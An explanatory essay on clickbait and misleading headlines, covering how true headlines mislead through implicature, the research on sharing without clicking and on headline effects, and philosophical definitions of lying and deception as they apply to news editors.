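# Clickbait and misleading headlines as a test of how language models judge intent and deception

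## What clickbait and misleading headlines are

Clickbait is a headline built to win a click, usually by withholding or exaggerating something. A misleading headline leads a reasonable reader to believe something the article does not support, whatever the writer intended. People often use the two terms interchangeably, and the two overlap, but a headline can be one without being the other. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to interpret and produce text from very large amounts of it, and researchers now test them on both kinds of headline. They give a model a headline, sometimes with its article, and ask whether the headline is clickbait, whether it misleads, or what its writer was trying to do. A model can be good at one of these judgments and poor at another.

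### The two jobs of a headline

A headline has to summarise a story and draw people to it. Rony (2025) reviews research on both jobs in *When News Headlines Go Wrong*, a doctoral dissertation on misleading headlines. Readers use the summary to decide which stories concern them. Publishers need to draw visitors because online news makes its money mostly from advertising, as Anđelić, Šipek and colleagues (2025) note in *What Makes You CLIC*. The two jobs conflict because headlines are short. An editor with room for nine words has to choose which fact to include, and the fact that draws the most visitors may not be the one that best represents the story. Rony cites one study of outlets that rewrote their headlines for Facebook and got more interaction than the original versions had on the outlets' own websites.

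The conflict matters more because many people don't read past the headline, even before sharing a story. The main evidence is *Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (Sundar et al., 2024), an analysis of more than 35 million public Facebook posts containing links, from 2017 to 2020. In around 75% of shares, the person sharing had not clicked the link first. According to a press release from Penn State, Sundar's university, the analysis covered links that US users had shared more than 100 times, so the figure describes fairly popular material on one platform.

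The 75% figure concerns only whether the sharer clicked, so it does not mean that 75% of shared links are never clicked. Other people may open the same link afterwards, and some sharers may have read the article elsewhere before posting it. Still, Sundar and colleagues reasonably conclude that much sharing rests on a quick look at the headline and the blurb beneath it. Someone who reads only the headline will miss any correction in the fourth paragraph. Fact-checkers working with Facebook's parent company had identified 2,969 of the links as leading to false content, and according to Penn State, users shared those links over 41 million times without clicking.

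### The hot-tea headline

Rony's main example is the real headline "Hot tea linked to increased risk of esophageal cancer". The article reports that drinking more than 700 millilitres of tea at above 60 °C was associated with a 90 percent higher risk of oesophageal cancer. Further down, it adds that in 2016 the World Health Organization's cancer agency had listed any drink above 65 °C among known or probable causes of cancer. By that classification, the danger comes from very hot drinks in general. Rony argues that someone who read only the headline might switch from tea to equally hot coffee and think the problem solved.

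The science behind the article bears him out. Islami, Poustchi and colleagues (2020), in *A prospective study of tea drinking temperature*, followed 50,045 people in northeastern Iran for a median of ten years and recorded 317 new cases of squamous cell carcinoma, one of the two main types of oesophageal cancer. They measured how hot each person's tea was. The 90 percent figure compares people who drank at least 700 millilitres a day at 60 °C or more with people who drank less than that, and cooler. Tea was what they measured, but they presented the result as evidence about hot beverages. The WHO agency, IARC (2016), had already classified very hot beverages as "probably carcinogenic", and its director attributed the effect to "the temperature, rather than the drinks themselves". (The classification concerns whether something can cause cancer at all. It gives no measure of how large the risk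 is.)

Newer evidence supports this. Papier, Gaitskell and colleagues (2026), in *Hot Drinks and Oesophageal Cancer*, pooled two British cohorts with 977,282 participants. People who liked their drinks very hot had about three times as high a risk of squamous cell carcinoma as people who liked them warm, and the pattern was similar for those who mainly drank tea and those who mainly drank coffee. The team found no such link for adenocarcinoma, the other main type of oesophageal cancer.

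The headline leaves out "very" and every drink except tea, which is enough to give a reader the wrong idea of what to avoid. Yet each word is accurate. The researchers did study tea and did find the link, so an editor could reasonably defend the headline as a faithful report of what they measured. This is a mild case, with no sensational language or invented facts, which makes it a better example than a lurid one.

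### Neighbouring terms

The word "clickbait" became popular in the mid-2000s, according to *Click it or Leave it* (Michaluk, Kubita and colleagues, 2026). The style most people associate with it came a little later, when sites such as Upworthy turned headlines like "you'll never guess what happened next" into a formula. Michaluk and colleagues distinguish information bait, which uses curiosity, from rage bait, which uses outrage. *Te Ahorré Un Click* (Spanish for "I saved you a click"), a study of Spanish-language news by Mordecki, Moncecchi and Couto (2025), gives an example of information bait: "Argentina's unofficial dollar: find out here its price today". The writer left out the price, which created what researchers call a curiosity gap, the gap readers feel between what a headline tells them and what it makes them want to know.

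Sensationalism is wording or selection meant to excite, and it need not create a false belief. For example, Anđelić and colleagues collected a Croatian headline that translates as "Sensation: Niko Kovač new coach of Bayern". The first word is meant to excite readers, but the rest gives all the news, and the annotators did not count the headline as clickbait.

Fake news is fabricated content. Rony's example is "Heat, garlic, and ginger can prevent COVID-19", a claim with no research behind it. A checker can catch a misleading headline by comparing it with its own article, which it fails to match. Catching fake news requires outside evidence, because a made-up headline may match its made-up article perfectly.

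Misleading headlines, by contrast, often accompany sound reporting. In *What's Left Unsaid?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) show that a news preview, the headline and picture that appear in a social-media feed, can mislead even when every detail is correct. In one of their examples, the preview suggests a coordinated crackdown on lawbreakers, while the full article focuses on public concern that the operations were too aggressive and were affecting ordinary immigrants.

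The last term, communicative intent, means what a writer wants a text to make readers believe, feel or do. At least part of the intent behind "find out here its price today" is easy to see, because the writer clearly wants a click. The intent behind the hot-tea headline is much harder to identify. Intent matters because deception, on the standard account, requires an intention to cause a false belief, while a headline can be misleading without one.

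### Does all clickbait mislead?

Rony thinks all clickbait headlines are misleading because they exaggerate or sensationalise, though many misleading headlines are not clickbait. His clickbait version of the running example is "Doctors Shocked: Drinking Hot Tea Might Kill You!", and few people would dispute that it misleads. But Rony defines clickbait as headlines that typically promise more than the article delivers or use hyperbole about it, so his conclusion follows almost automatically from his definition.

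Mordecki and colleagues define clickbait differently, as a technique of deliberately omitting part of the information to raise curiosity and entice a click. Readers are often disappointed afterwards, but the definition doesn't require it. The article under the Argentine headline did give the price, 145 pesos. Another headline in their collection, "Africa eradicates polio: How it achieved this historic milestone", led to a long article of good quality that explained how. They also distinguish clickbait from sensationalism. They don't count an Argentine celebrity story whose headline quotes the insults in full, because the headline leaves nothing to find out.

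Their definition has its own difficulty because every headline omits something. Mordecki and colleagues therefore ask whether the missing information is what the news is about. When a golfer tested positive for coronavirus during a PGA Tour tournament in June 2020, the case was the first of its kind and was news in itself, so a headline without the golfer's name was not clickbait. By November, matches were going ahead despite positive tests, and a football fan would need to know which player would miss the game. Mordecki and colleagues counted "A Real Madrid player tested positive" as clickbait because it left that out. The two headlines have nearly the same wording, so the label depends on what readers already knew when the headline appeared.

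Others take a position in between. *An Interpretable Benchmark for Clickbait Detection and Tactic Attribution* (2025) uses the term "deceptive clickbait" for headlines that entice readers and also mislead them outright about the content, which implies that other clickbait does not. Michaluk and colleagues write that clickbait headlines are "not always factually false" but often rely on exaggerated or misleading phrasing.

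Much of this disagreement is about words, but some of it is substantive. A headline can create a false belief about the world or about the article. Mordecki and colleagues describe a story headed "Will vaccination against coronavirus be mandatory?" whose text never settles the matter. The headline creates no false belief about vaccination, but it leads readers to expect an answer in the article, and a defender of Rony's view could fairly call that misleading too. That defence doesn't work for the Argentine dollar headline, because readers expect a price and find it. The headline may annoy readers and waste their time, but it creates neither kind of false belief. This one case is enough to refute the claim that all clickbait misleads, unless the definition of clickbait excludes it.

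Anđelić and colleagues had volunteers label 2,907 headlines, drawn broadly from Croatian news sites, without seeing the articles. The volunteers marked 1,536 of them, about 53 percent, as clickbait. If clickbait always misled, more than half of these headlines would be misleading, and the volunteers could tell without reading the articles. More likely, they were responding to style. Anđelić and colleagues warn that labelling from headlines alone can misclassify those that are sensational but accurate.

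### Three questions

Someone who calls a headline deceptive makes three judgments, usually without noticing: what a reader would conclude from it, whether the article supports that conclusion, and whether the writer meant readers to reach it.

A checker needs to work out what a reader would take from a headline before comparing it with the article. The words of the hot-tea headline match the article, which does report a link between hot tea and cancer. But a reader would conclude from the headline that tea is the thing to avoid, which doesn't match the article. Li and colleagues therefore have a model write down what a person would understand from the preview alone, then from the full article, and then compare the two. A preview counts as misleading if the difference substantially shifts how the reader sees the event or its implications.

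Like most attempts to label headlines, that procedure covers the first two questions but leaves out the writer. Rony limits his study to headlines that mislead unintentionally, so as not to ascribe malice to journalists. Mordecki and colleagues include "deliberately" in their definition of clickbait but drop it when they label real headlines, explaining that "we cannot discern the author's intent". Both decisions are sensible, but the resulting labels of "misleading" or "clickbait" don't show whether anyone meant to deceive, so a model that learns to reproduce them has not thereby learned to detect deception.

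Headlines are practical for studying these judgments. They are so short that one can often trace a false conclusion to a single word, in this case "tea". The article is also at hand, so a person can usually check the answer to the second question without further research. This is rarely possible for a doubtful remark in conversation or a claim in an advertisement.

The third answer, though, is usually hidden. The editor who wrote the hot-tea headline may have copied the subject of the study in good faith, cut "and other very hot drinks" to save space, or expected tea drinkers to be alarmed enough to click. The headline and the article would be the same in every case, so a model that confidently names one of these motives is either guessing or relying on something outside the two texts, such as the outlet's reputation.

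## How a headline misleads without saying anything false

A reader who gives up tea for coffee because of the hot-tea headline is assuming that other drinks are safer, which isn't in the headline. People constantly infer more than they hear or read, mostly correctly, and conversation would be much slower if they didn't. Two theories of how they do it, relevance theory and Grice's account of implicature, explain most of the ways a true headline can mislead.

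### Implicature

The philosopher Paul Grice coined the term "implicature" for something a speaker conveys without stating it. Suppose a manager asks whether the report and the slides are ready, and a colleague replies, "The slides are ready." The manager will conclude that the report isn't, although the colleague didn't say so.

Grice's explanation is that listeners assume a speaker is cooperating with them. He thought cooperative speakers follow four maxims. They give as much information as the listener needs and no more (quantity), say only what they believe and have evidence for (quality), stay relevant (relation), and speak clearly (manner). A cooperative colleague would have mentioned the report if it were ready, so the listener infers that it probably isn't.

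The manager's conclusion may be wrong even though the colleague's sentence is true. The colleague can also cancel the implication without contradicting herself, by adding "and so is the report, actually". An article can cancel what its headline implies in the same way. If the fourth paragraph corrects the false impression, the headline remains defensible, but anyone who read only the headline is still misled.

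### Relevance theory

Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's relevance theory (1986) replaced Grice's list of maxims with a trade-off between reward and effort. *You Won't Believe What's in this Paper!* (Scott, 2021) applies the theory to clickbait. Information is relevant to people if it strengthens or overturns one of their assumptions, or combines with one to produce a new conclusion. The more effort it takes to process, the less relevant it is. Anyone who addresses other people implies that the message will be worth their effort.

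Listeners try the easiest interpretation first and stop when they reach one that is rewarding enough. They complete what the words express, for example by deciding who "he" is or which team "the team" means. Relevance theorists call the result the explicature, and they call the further conclusions listeners draw from it the implicatures. A headline can mislead through either one. A reader who quickly finds an exciting meaning has no reason to look for a duller one.

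In 2003, Daniel Dor used relevance theory to describe how copy editors at an Israeli national newspaper wrote headlines, which he called "relevance optimizers". In Scott's summary, Dor held that a headline gives readers as much as possible for very little effort, and that only those with a particular interest need to read on. Jodłowiec (2022), in *Deceptive clickbaits in the relevance-theoretic lens*, quotes his view that a headline should give readers the best "deal" by itself. On this account, people who rely on headlines are using them as intended, so it would be unfair to blame them for not reading the article.

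### Withheld reference and the curiosity gap

Clickbait withholds information to make readers curious. In 1994, the psychologist George Loewenstein described curiosity as a feeling of deprivation that comes from noticing a gap in one's knowledge. To exploit it, a headline writer must reveal enough for readers to notice the gap but too little to close it. Scott quotes Peter Koechley, a co-founder of Upworthy, on how much to reveal: "Too vague, and nobody cares. Too specific, and nobody needs to click." Upworthy's staff wrote 25 headlines for each item and tested the finalists.

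Koechley gave two headlines for one story, "Obama says gay marriage should be legal" for people using a search engine and "Now THIS is why I voted for Barack Obama" for social media. According to Scott, the first is a complete piece of news, while readers learn from the second only that somebody voted for Obama and had a reason. That is hardly news, but readers assume that the writer thought the message worth their attention. They therefore expect to find something worthwhile elsewhere, and "THIS" points to the link.

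To see how common such wording is, Scott compared 16,000 headlines from sites with a reputation for clickbait, such as BuzzFeed and Upworthy, with 16,000 from outlets such as *The New York Times* and Wikinews. On her measure, "these" was roughly a thousand times as frequent on the clickbait sites and "this" about thirty times as frequent, while "those" showed no significant difference. Her explanation is that "this" and "these" point to something behind the link. "That" and "those" usually point to something readers already know about, as in "That Phone Scolding Incident". Abhijnan Chakraborty and colleagues had compiled both collections for a 2016 paper on detecting clickbait, sorting the headlines by outlet reputation. The outlets also cover different subjects, so the figures reflect the house style of certain sites and don't measure how often such wording misleads.

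A headline that withholds a name can mislead, though it doesn't always. For example, readers of the invented headline "This one food can damage your kidneys" will assume that they eat the food and that the danger applies to them, since otherwise the warning would hardly be worth their time. The article is about star fruit, which is dangerous mainly to people who already have kidney disease. The headline is true, but most readers could have ignored it if it had named the fruit.

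Exaggeration widens the gap. Scott's example is "12 Mind-blowing Ways to Eat Polenta", which led to twelve fairly ordinary recipes. Few people can picture a mind-blowing way to eat polenta, so they click to find out. Any false belief the headline creates is about the article and does little harm.

### The obvious reading and the true one

Some headlines have two possible meanings, and the one that comes to mind first is wrong. Jodłowiec discusses a headline about a five-year-old boy who died during a funeral. The boy drowned while his parents were at a funeral, but most readers will take "during" to mean that he was there and conclude that something terrible happened at the ceremony. Jodłowiec's accurate alternative is "Unsupervised 5-Year-Old Drowns While Parents Attend Funeral", which is sad but doesn't leave readers wondering how he died.

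A second example depends on what readers already care about. In Poland, a headline that translates as "The Polish national team coach dies" will make most people think of football. The man who died was a former coach of the national junior volleyball team. Jodłowiec treats the wording as compatible with the article. That is generous, because a former coach of a junior team is not obviously "the national team coach", and a strict fact-checker could fairly call the headline false.

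Jodłowiec also shows how a writer can stretch the meaning of a single word. One headline promised the "tragic" real-life story of the actor Tom Hanks, but the article described projects that had disappointed him, a father who worked long hours, and a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes. Jodłowiec and two friends collected 22 such headlines over four months in 2020 by noting the ones they came across, so the collection illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how common it is.

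*Pragmatic mechanisms of manipulation in Russian online media* (Apresjan and Orlov, 2022) requires clickbait to have two meanings, an obvious one that misrepresents the article and a much less obvious one that is correct. This definition is narrower than most and makes all clickbait misleading. In the paper's collection of Russian headlines, the main device was a false generalized implicature, which is something the wording suggests in almost any context. For example, "some passengers survived" suggests that others died. Writers created these implicatures by flouting the maxims of quantity, manner or relevance, and the articles then cancelled them.

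Apresjan and Orlov also tested the headlines in an online experiment and found that a headline attracted clicks only if it was not obviously false and made a dull story seem more important. The first condition suggests that writers who chase clicks will tend to end up with headlines whose false readings are hard to spot.

Jodłowiec compares these headlines to jokes, in which the set-up leads the audience to one meaning and the punchline forces them to drop it. The comparison is good, except that people who hear a joke nearly always hear the punchline, while many readers never open the article that would correct their first interpretation of the headline.

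### Leaving out and narrowing down

A headline can mislead by omission because readers assume that the writer has included anything that would substantially change the story (the maxim of quantity). Rony cites a headline that began "Amazon Workers Left In Tears After Boss Lays Everyone Off". The workers delivered parcels for Amazon but were employees of a separate contractor. Without that fact, readers will think that Amazon dismissed them.

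A headline can mislead by leaving out a number. In Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024), misinformation researcher Jennifer Allen says the most popular story on Facebook in the run-up to the 2020 US election was about military ballots in the trash, most of them votes for Donald Trump. The story was true, but the headline left out that there were only nine ballots, seven of them for Trump. Even if no word in the headline suggested a large number, readers could infer one from the story's prominence, since nine ballots would not normally be national news.

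The hot-tea headline misleads by being too narrow. If the danger came from any very hot drink, a cooperative writer would presumably have written "hot drinks", so readers infer that tea itself is the danger. The manager used the same reasoning to conclude that the report wasn't ready. A headline can also mislead by being too broad. Another of Rony's examples is "Sleeping with the light on may be harmful to you". The finding was about moderate light, but someone with a dim night-light will probably think it applies to them.

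### Certainty, cause and emotion

Readers also rely on the maxim of quality, so they expect a writer's evidence to be as strong as the wording suggests. The headline "Scientists believe they've detected mysterious radio signal from alien planet" hedges with the word "believe", but Rony still classed it as misleading and added "pending confirmation" in his corrected version. A reader may assume that scientists have usually checked what they say they believe, but these scientists had not finished checking.

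Suggesting causation without asserting it is even easier. In early 2021 the *Chicago Tribune* published a story whose headline began "A healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine" and added that the CDC, the US public health agency, was investigating why. The headline gives only the order of events, but readers will wonder why it mentions the vaccine and the doctor's good health, and the easiest explanation is that the vaccine killed him. The mention of an investigation is accurate and sounds cautious, but it also makes the suspicion look official. According to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), the body of the article acknowledged that the cause of death was uncertain.

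Emotional wording can imply a separate claim. One headline in Rony's collection is "Bloody secret revealed: Blood of unborn cows used to create lab-grown meat". The words before the colon are there to shock, but "secret" also suggests that someone was hiding the fact that follows, and many readers will take that in without noticing that it is a claim.

### The question headline

A headline phrased as a question can't be false, because it makes no claim. In 2009 the technology journalist Ian Betteridge criticised the headline "Did Last.fm Just Hand Over User Listening Data to the RIAA?", about a music website and the US record industry's trade body. His maxim, now known as Betteridge's law, is that the answer to any headline ending in a question mark is no. He argued that journalists use the form when they lack the facts to support a story but want to run it anyway.

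The maxim is inaccurate as a statistical claim. A data scientist named Linander examined 26,000 articles from 13 news sites in 2015 and found 766 question headlines. About half asked a yes-or-no question. The answer was yes for 20 percent of the 766 and no for 17 percent, and for 16 percent he couldn't tell.

Betteridge's explanation of how question headlines work is better than his law. People rarely ask in public whether a company has betrayed its users without some reason to think it has, so readers infer that the journalist has a reason. In a 1913 libel case, the Supreme Court of Oklahoma refused to let a publisher escape liability "through the use of a question mark" when everyone could see the damaging meaning.

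### What happens when people read the article

Experiments can test whether readers actually draw these inferences and whether reading the article corrects them. In *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines*, Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2014) gave people whole articles under headlines that matched either the main point or a secondary one. One factual article, about burglary, reported two opposing trends, and its headline could stress either. Pacific Standard's *Poorly Chosen Headlines Can Hurt Your Memory* reports 51 participants, all undergraduates. They scored 46 percent on a memory quiz with a misleading headline and 58 percent with a fitting one.

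StatsChat's *How headlines sometimes matter* (2014) quotes a *New Yorker* account of the results for factual articles. Participants better remembered details that fitted the headline than details that didn't, but their inferences remained sound, apparently because they noticed the mismatch and corrected for it.

The results for opinion articles were different. One article, on genetically modified food, contrasted a statement from a fictional unreliable source with the opposing case. Big Think reports that the headline influenced what participants thought about the content, as did the headline of an article on fluoride in drinking water. In a second experiment by Ecker and colleagues, headlines affected people's impressions of a face pictured with the article.

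With a sample of only 51 students, the 12-point gap could easily be larger or smaller in the general population. But these participants had the full text in front of them, which should have made it harder for a headline to mislead them. Reading the article corrects some of the false impression, but apparently less of it when the article weighs opposing views.

### Vaccine headlines on Facebook

A much larger study, *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (Allen, Watts and Rand, 2024), tested how headlines affect people's intentions to get a COVID-19 vaccine. Its experiments had 18,725 participants in total. Some saw headlines from 130 vaccine-related stories and were asked whether they intended to get vaccinated, while others rated the headlines for qualities such as plausibility. The best predictor of a drop in intentions was how strongly a headline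 suggested that the vaccine harms people's health. According to CIDRAP's *Study*, a news summary from the University of Minnesota, this held whether or not the headline was true.

Allen and colleagues then used crowd ratings and machine learning to predict how 13,206 vaccine-related links, all widely shared on Facebook in the first three months of 2021, affected people's intention to get vaccinated. They multiplied each link's effect by its number of views. Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation did more harm per view but received only 8.7 million of the 2.7 billion views. They lowered the intention to get vaccinated by an estimated 0.05 percentage points, averaged over all US Facebook users. Unflagged stories that cast doubt on the vaccine lowered it by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much. The headline about the doctor alone had 54.9 million views, more than six times as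 many as all the flagged links combined.

These totals are projections from survey answers, and nobody observed who went on to get vaccinated. The "vaccine-skeptical" category can also include headlines that aren't misleading. For example, a headline about a confirmed, rare side effect suggests that the vaccine can harm people, but it may be fair. So the 46-fold difference compares flagged falsehoods with a broad class of discouraging stories, only some of which create a false belief. The experiments support the narrower conclusion that what a headline suggests can influence people even when the headline is true.

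### Correcting the headline

Rony tested the remedy with 399 people recruited through Amazon's crowdworking site. He took nine misleading headlines and corrected each one, changing as few words as possible. He added a sign of uncertainty to three, restored context to three, and removed emotional wording from three. Each participant saw one set of three headlines, either all misleading or all corrected, and nobody saw the articles. One factual question per headline counted towards a score out of 3.

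| Correction | Misleading version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| Adding uncertainty | 0.78 | 2.03 |
| Restoring context | 0.88 | 1.97 |
| Removing emotional wording | 0.81 | 1.82 |

People typically answered fewer than one question in three correctly with the misleading headlines, and about two in three with the corrected ones. The emotional headlines are the most interesting because correcting them only removed words. Participants understood the story better even though they had no additional facts.

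The size of the improvement should be read with some caution. Rony wrote the corrections himself and first tried out the material on 20 people. He wanted at least 70 percent correct answers for each corrected headline and at least 20 points more than for the misleading one, and he reworded three pairs that fell short. This is a reasonable way to make sure that a correction is noticeable, but it means he partly selected for the improvement he later measured. The three corrections also can't be ranked against each other, because each was tested with different headlines and questions.

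Rony found that correcting misleading headlines caused no significant drop in people's interest in reading or sharing the stories, or in how often they picked the headline from a list of four. His sample was only large enough to detect a medium-sized effect, so he may have missed a small loss of clicks, which could still matter to a publisher. Readers found the corrected headlines significantly more credible only where he had removed emotional wording. They evidently distrusted "Bloody secret revealed", but they found headlines with missing context about as believable as the complete ones, because nothing in those headlines made the omission apparent.

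### What a judge has to check

Every fact in the headline about the doctor is true. He was healthy, he died, he had received the vaccine two weeks earlier, and the CDC was investigating. Checking these facts one by one misses the suggestion that the vaccine killed him, because the headline never states it. In MIT Sloan's account, David Rand, one of Allen's co-authors, advises journalists to ask whether a headline is "likely to cause inaccurate perceptions", as well as whether it is false.

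A judge, human or machine, therefore has to start from what readers will infer, which requires knowing the audience. Only someone who knows that Poles will think of football can see what is wrong with the headline about the coach. The judge also needs restraint, because a determined critic can find a false suggestion in almost any sentence. Relevance theory can help here, because it counts only the inference an ordinary reader reaches first and with least effort, so a remote possibility doesn't make a headline misleading.

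Rony's corrections suggest a test for a headline, which is to add the few words from the article that seem to be missing, such as "moderate" or "nine", and see whether a reader would now believe something different. Adding "nine" makes the ballot story read as a local mistake instead of a national scandal. If the added words don't change what a reader would conclude, the original headline was short but not misleading.

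## What separates deception from sensationalism and honest error

Changing "Hot tea" to "Very hot drinks" alters what readers conclude from the headline, so the original misleads. But this test doesn't show what the editor intended. She may have misread the study, wanted some drama, or set out to fool people, and most philosophers would call the headline deceptive only in the last case. The difference matters in practice because better checking can reduce honest mistakes but won't stop an editor who already knows what her headline suggests.

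### The standard definition

The *Oxford English Dictionary* defines deceiving as causing someone to believe what is false. James Mahon finds this much too broad in his survey of the philosophical literature, *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008). Under the dictionary definition, a white object deceives people when it looks red in a certain light. Steffi would deceive Paul if she told him about a talk on Lewis, meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and he thought she meant C. S. Lewis. She would also deceive him if she told him in good faith that there was no talk on Friday and turned out to be wrong.

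Some philosophers accept these results, but many hold that nobody can deceive by accident or by mistake. They use "mislead" for causing a false belief with or without meaning to, and keep "deceive" for doing it on purpose. On the traditional definition, to deceive people is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Let p be the claim that tea itself, rather than heat, raises the risk of cancer. An editor deceives a reader about p only if:

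- p is false;
- the editor believes that p is false;
- she intends the reader to believe p;
- the reader comes to believe p because of what she did.

"Deceive", like "persuade", therefore implies success, so an editor whose trick fools nobody has only tried to deceive. The definition doesn't require a false statement, or any statement at all. People can deceive by wearing a wedding ring when they are single, by packing a bag as if for a holiday, or by asking a question. A headline phrased as a question can therefore deceive too.

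Several philosophers want a wider definition of deception. One change that is easy to accept is to include causing someone to keep a false belief. If a reader was about to drop the idea that tea causes cancer and a headline persuades her to keep it, she is no better off than someone who got the idea from the headline.

Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan went further in 1977 and counted it as deception to stop someone from acquiring a true belief. That would include a lot of ordinary clickbait, such as the Argentine headline about the dollar, which kept the price from everyone who didn't click. The obvious reply, given in Mahon's survey, is that ignorance is different from error. Not knowing the capital of Estonia is different from believing it is Riga. The reply is convincing for headlines, because readers who know that they don't know the price can look it up, while readers who wrongly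 blame tea have no reason to check.

### Lying, and misleading with true words

On the traditional definition, lying means telling another person something one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. This can include addressing a general audience, so a newspaper can lie to its readers. Unlike deception, a lie doesn't have to fool anyone, and the statement can turn out to be true. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner named Pablo Ibbieta tries to mislead his guards by saying that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. By chance the comrade is there, and the guards arrest him. Ibbieta lied to the guards without deceiving them about where the man was.

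People can also deceive without lying. In an example from the linguists Coleman and Kay, John asks Mary, whom he is dating, whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she had a date with Valentino the night before. Philosophers use the word "palter" for a true statement made to deceive.

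The philosopher Jennifer Saul uses Bill Clinton's statement "There is no improper relationship" as an example of misleading without lying. The present tense made the statement true, but he meant listeners to conclude that there had never been one. Saul defines lying as saying something the speaker believes to be false while thinking they are vouching for its truth, with exceptions for slips of the tongue, metaphor, hyperbole and irony. Clinton believed what he literally said, so he did not lie under this definition.

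The hot-tea headline isn't a lie on either definition, whatever the editor intended, because researchers did link hot tea to cancer and she knows it. If she deceives her readers, she does so implicitly, by getting them to infer something false. A writer who knowingly gave the wrong death toll in a headline would deceive explicitly. Jörg Meibauer doesn't think this difference separates misleading from lying. He holds that someone who uses a true statement to imply something they believe is false is lying, so on his view an editor who wanted readers to blame tea would be a liar.

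### Is "deceptive" clickbait a lie?

In *Deceptive clickbaits in the relevance-theoretic lens*, the linguist Jodłowiec concludes that the real headlines she collected are "not strictly speaking lies", because their wording also fits the articles. She adds that lies aim to produce a false belief, whereas these headlines only misrepresent what the article is about.

That contrast is hard to maintain. Someone who sees the headline "The Polish national team coach dies" and assumes it means the football coach has false beliefs about both the article and who died.

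Scott (2023) rejects Jodłowiec's conclusions in a reply in the *Journal of Pragmatics*. According to Scott, Jodłowiec holds readers responsible for the misunderstanding. Like Jodłowiec, Scott uses relevance theory, but argues that readers are entitled to take the newsworthy interpretation as the intended one, which makes the writer responsible. Scott then considers two ways of distinguishing lying from misleading and finds that at least some of the headlines count as lies under both.

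Scott's argument about responsibility is more convincing, because the writer knows the story and chooses the words that the reader has to rely on. Whether the headlines are lies depends on how much of their meaning counts as what the writer "says". If only the meaning of the words by themselves counts, the writer of the coach headline says that the coach of some Polish national team has died, and can argue that this is roughly true. If the whole explicature counts, including the team that readers will obviously fill in, the writer says that the football coach has died. The writer knew this was false, and people who publish news normally vouch for its truth, so the writer lied by Saul's definition.

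The same argument doesn't make the hot-tea headline a lie, because its false suggestion about tea is an implicature, not part of the explicature.

The standard definition of deception covers both true and false statements, so the charge doesn't depend on which side is right about lying. It depends on whether the writer intended the false belief. Jodłowiec describes the ultimate goal of clickbait as purely commercial, so a writer could protest that she only wanted clicks. This is a weak defence if she planned to get them by making people think the football coach had died, because people intend the means they choose as well as the end. It is a better defence if she had learned that short, vague headlines do well and never thought about why.

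### Deception without intention

Animals deceive one another, though most of them probably can't intend to. Female *Photuris* fireflies answer the mating flashes of *Photinus* males by imitating the flash of a *Photinus* female, then eat the males that come down. Biologists and philosophers have had to define this kind of deception without referring to the sender's intentions.

The most common definition, associated with the philosopher Brian Skyrms, has three conditions. The signal carries misinformation, sending it systematically benefits the sender, and the receiver ends up misled. "Misinformation" here means that the signal makes something false more probable. In the case of the headline, with p as before:

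P(p | headline) > P(p), where p is false.

The headline might raise a reader's estimate of the chance that tea itself is dangerous from one in ten to six in ten. The word "systematically" excludes accidents, since one lucky mistake doesn't explain why a sender keeps sending a signal.

Jonathan Birch has proposed testing instead whether the sender's strategy exploits a response that serves the receiver well in other circumstances. This test fits health headlines closely. Clicking on a warning about something you drink every day is a sensible habit, because the warning may apply to you. A headline exploits that habit if it gets someone who drinks lukewarm tea to click by making the danger seem to apply to him.

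Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, find the standard biological definitions of deception inadequate and propose a functional account. On their account, a state is deceptive if its function is to misinform, even if the deceiver gains nothing from it. Krstić (2024), in *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception*, extends this to people. He defines a thing's function as the effect that explains why it spread or survived in competition with others. For example, the function of zebra stripes is to deter biting flies, because that is how striped zebras came to outbreed stripeless ones. On this view, behaviour is deceptive if its function is to mislead and it does mislead someone. Krstić calls it "deceitful" only if the person also intends to mislead.

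Krstić gives the example of women in Renaissance Venice who took belladonna extract to widen their pupils. Wide pupils are a sign of sexual arousal, and he argues that the false impression of arousal made the women more attractive. They knew that the extract worked but not why. A headline writer who repeats whatever brought in readers last week may also know what works without knowing why.

The account also counts people as deceivers if they wear red lipstick or put on make-up because it is fashionable, and many will feel that a word this broad can no longer be used to accuse anyone. Krstić answers that we do feel tricked when we find out that someone looks quite different without heavy make-up. He also considers the objection that his argument is circular because it uses such cases to support the theory and the theory to classify the cases. He replies that rival theories of biological deception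 classify them in the same way. But those theories leave out intention too, so his reply won't persuade anyone who thinks that human deception requires it.

Still, unlike the traditional account, the functional account can describe an organisation with a settled practice that works by misleading people, even though nobody in it decided to mislead anyone.

### Bluffs, recklessness and exaggeration

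Suppose two hardened negotiators each falsely say "That is the highest I can go", and neither believes the other. Thomas Carson argues that they aren't lying, because in that setting neither is guaranteeing that the statement is true. Roy Sorensen, who defines lying as asserting what one doesn't believe, calls such a falsehood a bald-faced lie. Neither the standard definition nor the functional account counts it as deception, because nobody acquires a false belief. Both can count it as deception if one negotiator is a beginner who believes the other's figure.

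Much clickbait can deceive some readers but not others. People who have seen hundreds of headlines beginning "You won't believe" expect very little from the next one, while someone new to the internet may believe it. Distrustful readers can still be misled, just as a poker player who knows that her opponent expects a bluff can mislead him by betting on a strong hand.

The accounts disagree more sharply about recklessness. Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe, but he convinces Gertrude that it is, and the bridge turns out to be dangerous. On the traditional definition, he hasn't deceived her, because he didn't believe the bridge was unsafe. Carson's revised definition requires only that the deceiver not believe the claim, so Michael has deceived her. Mahon's survey treats the case for this revision as less than compelling, but it seems right for journalism, because otherwise an editor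 could avoid deceiving readers by not reading the studies she writes about.

On a functional account, it matters why the recklessness continues. A newsroom may skip checking because checking costs money, in which case the errors are a by-product. But it may instead keep the habit because it has found that unchecked stories do better when they leave readers with exciting false beliefs. Misleading readers is then part of the habit's function, even if each editor thinks of skipping checks only as a way to save time.

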